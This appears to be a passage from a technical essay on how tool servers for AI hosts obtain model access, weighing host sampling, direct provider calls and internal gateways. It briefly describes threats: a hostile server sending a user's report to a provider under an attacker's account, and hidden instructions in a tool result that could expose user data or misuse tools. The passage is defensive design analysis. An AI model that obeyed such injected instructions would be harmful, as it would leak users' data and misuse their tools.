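Network restrictions become weaker too. A local summariser that relies on sampling doesn't need the internet, so a host could run it in a sandbox with no outside connections. If the summariser calls a model provider directly, the sandbox has to allow connections to that provider. A hostile server could then send the report to the provider under the attacker's own account, and a rule that checks only the destination address would allow the request.

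These losses matter less where the server already runs on someone else's machines, because such a server could always send any file it received to any provider without the user seeing. Most clients also never supported sampling, so servers that needed a model had to get access to one another way. The clearest loss is for users who ran trustworthy local servers with a well-built client, because they had the host's controls and will no longer have them.

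Many tools can avoid a separate model call. The summariser could return the text of the report as an ordinary tool result and let the main model summarise it. The host then keeps its choice of model, its log and its control over spending, and nobody needs another key. However, the whole report enters the main conversation, where it takes up space and where a hidden instruction could expose the user's data or misuse their tools. An isolated model call started by the host instead of the server would avoid most of that danger.

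If a server needs its own model access, a company can route it through an internal gateway to the model provider. The gateway gives each server a separate key that works for only one model and has a daily limit, and it records every prompt and completion. If the summariser behaves oddly, an administrator can cancel its key without affecting other servers. This restores the central log and the budget, although the gateway can't link a prompt to the user message that led to it unless the host and server pass that information on. The gateway works only if the server's developer lets customers set the provider's address. A private user is unlikely to run one, but can at least create a separate key for each server and set the lowest practical spending limit on it.
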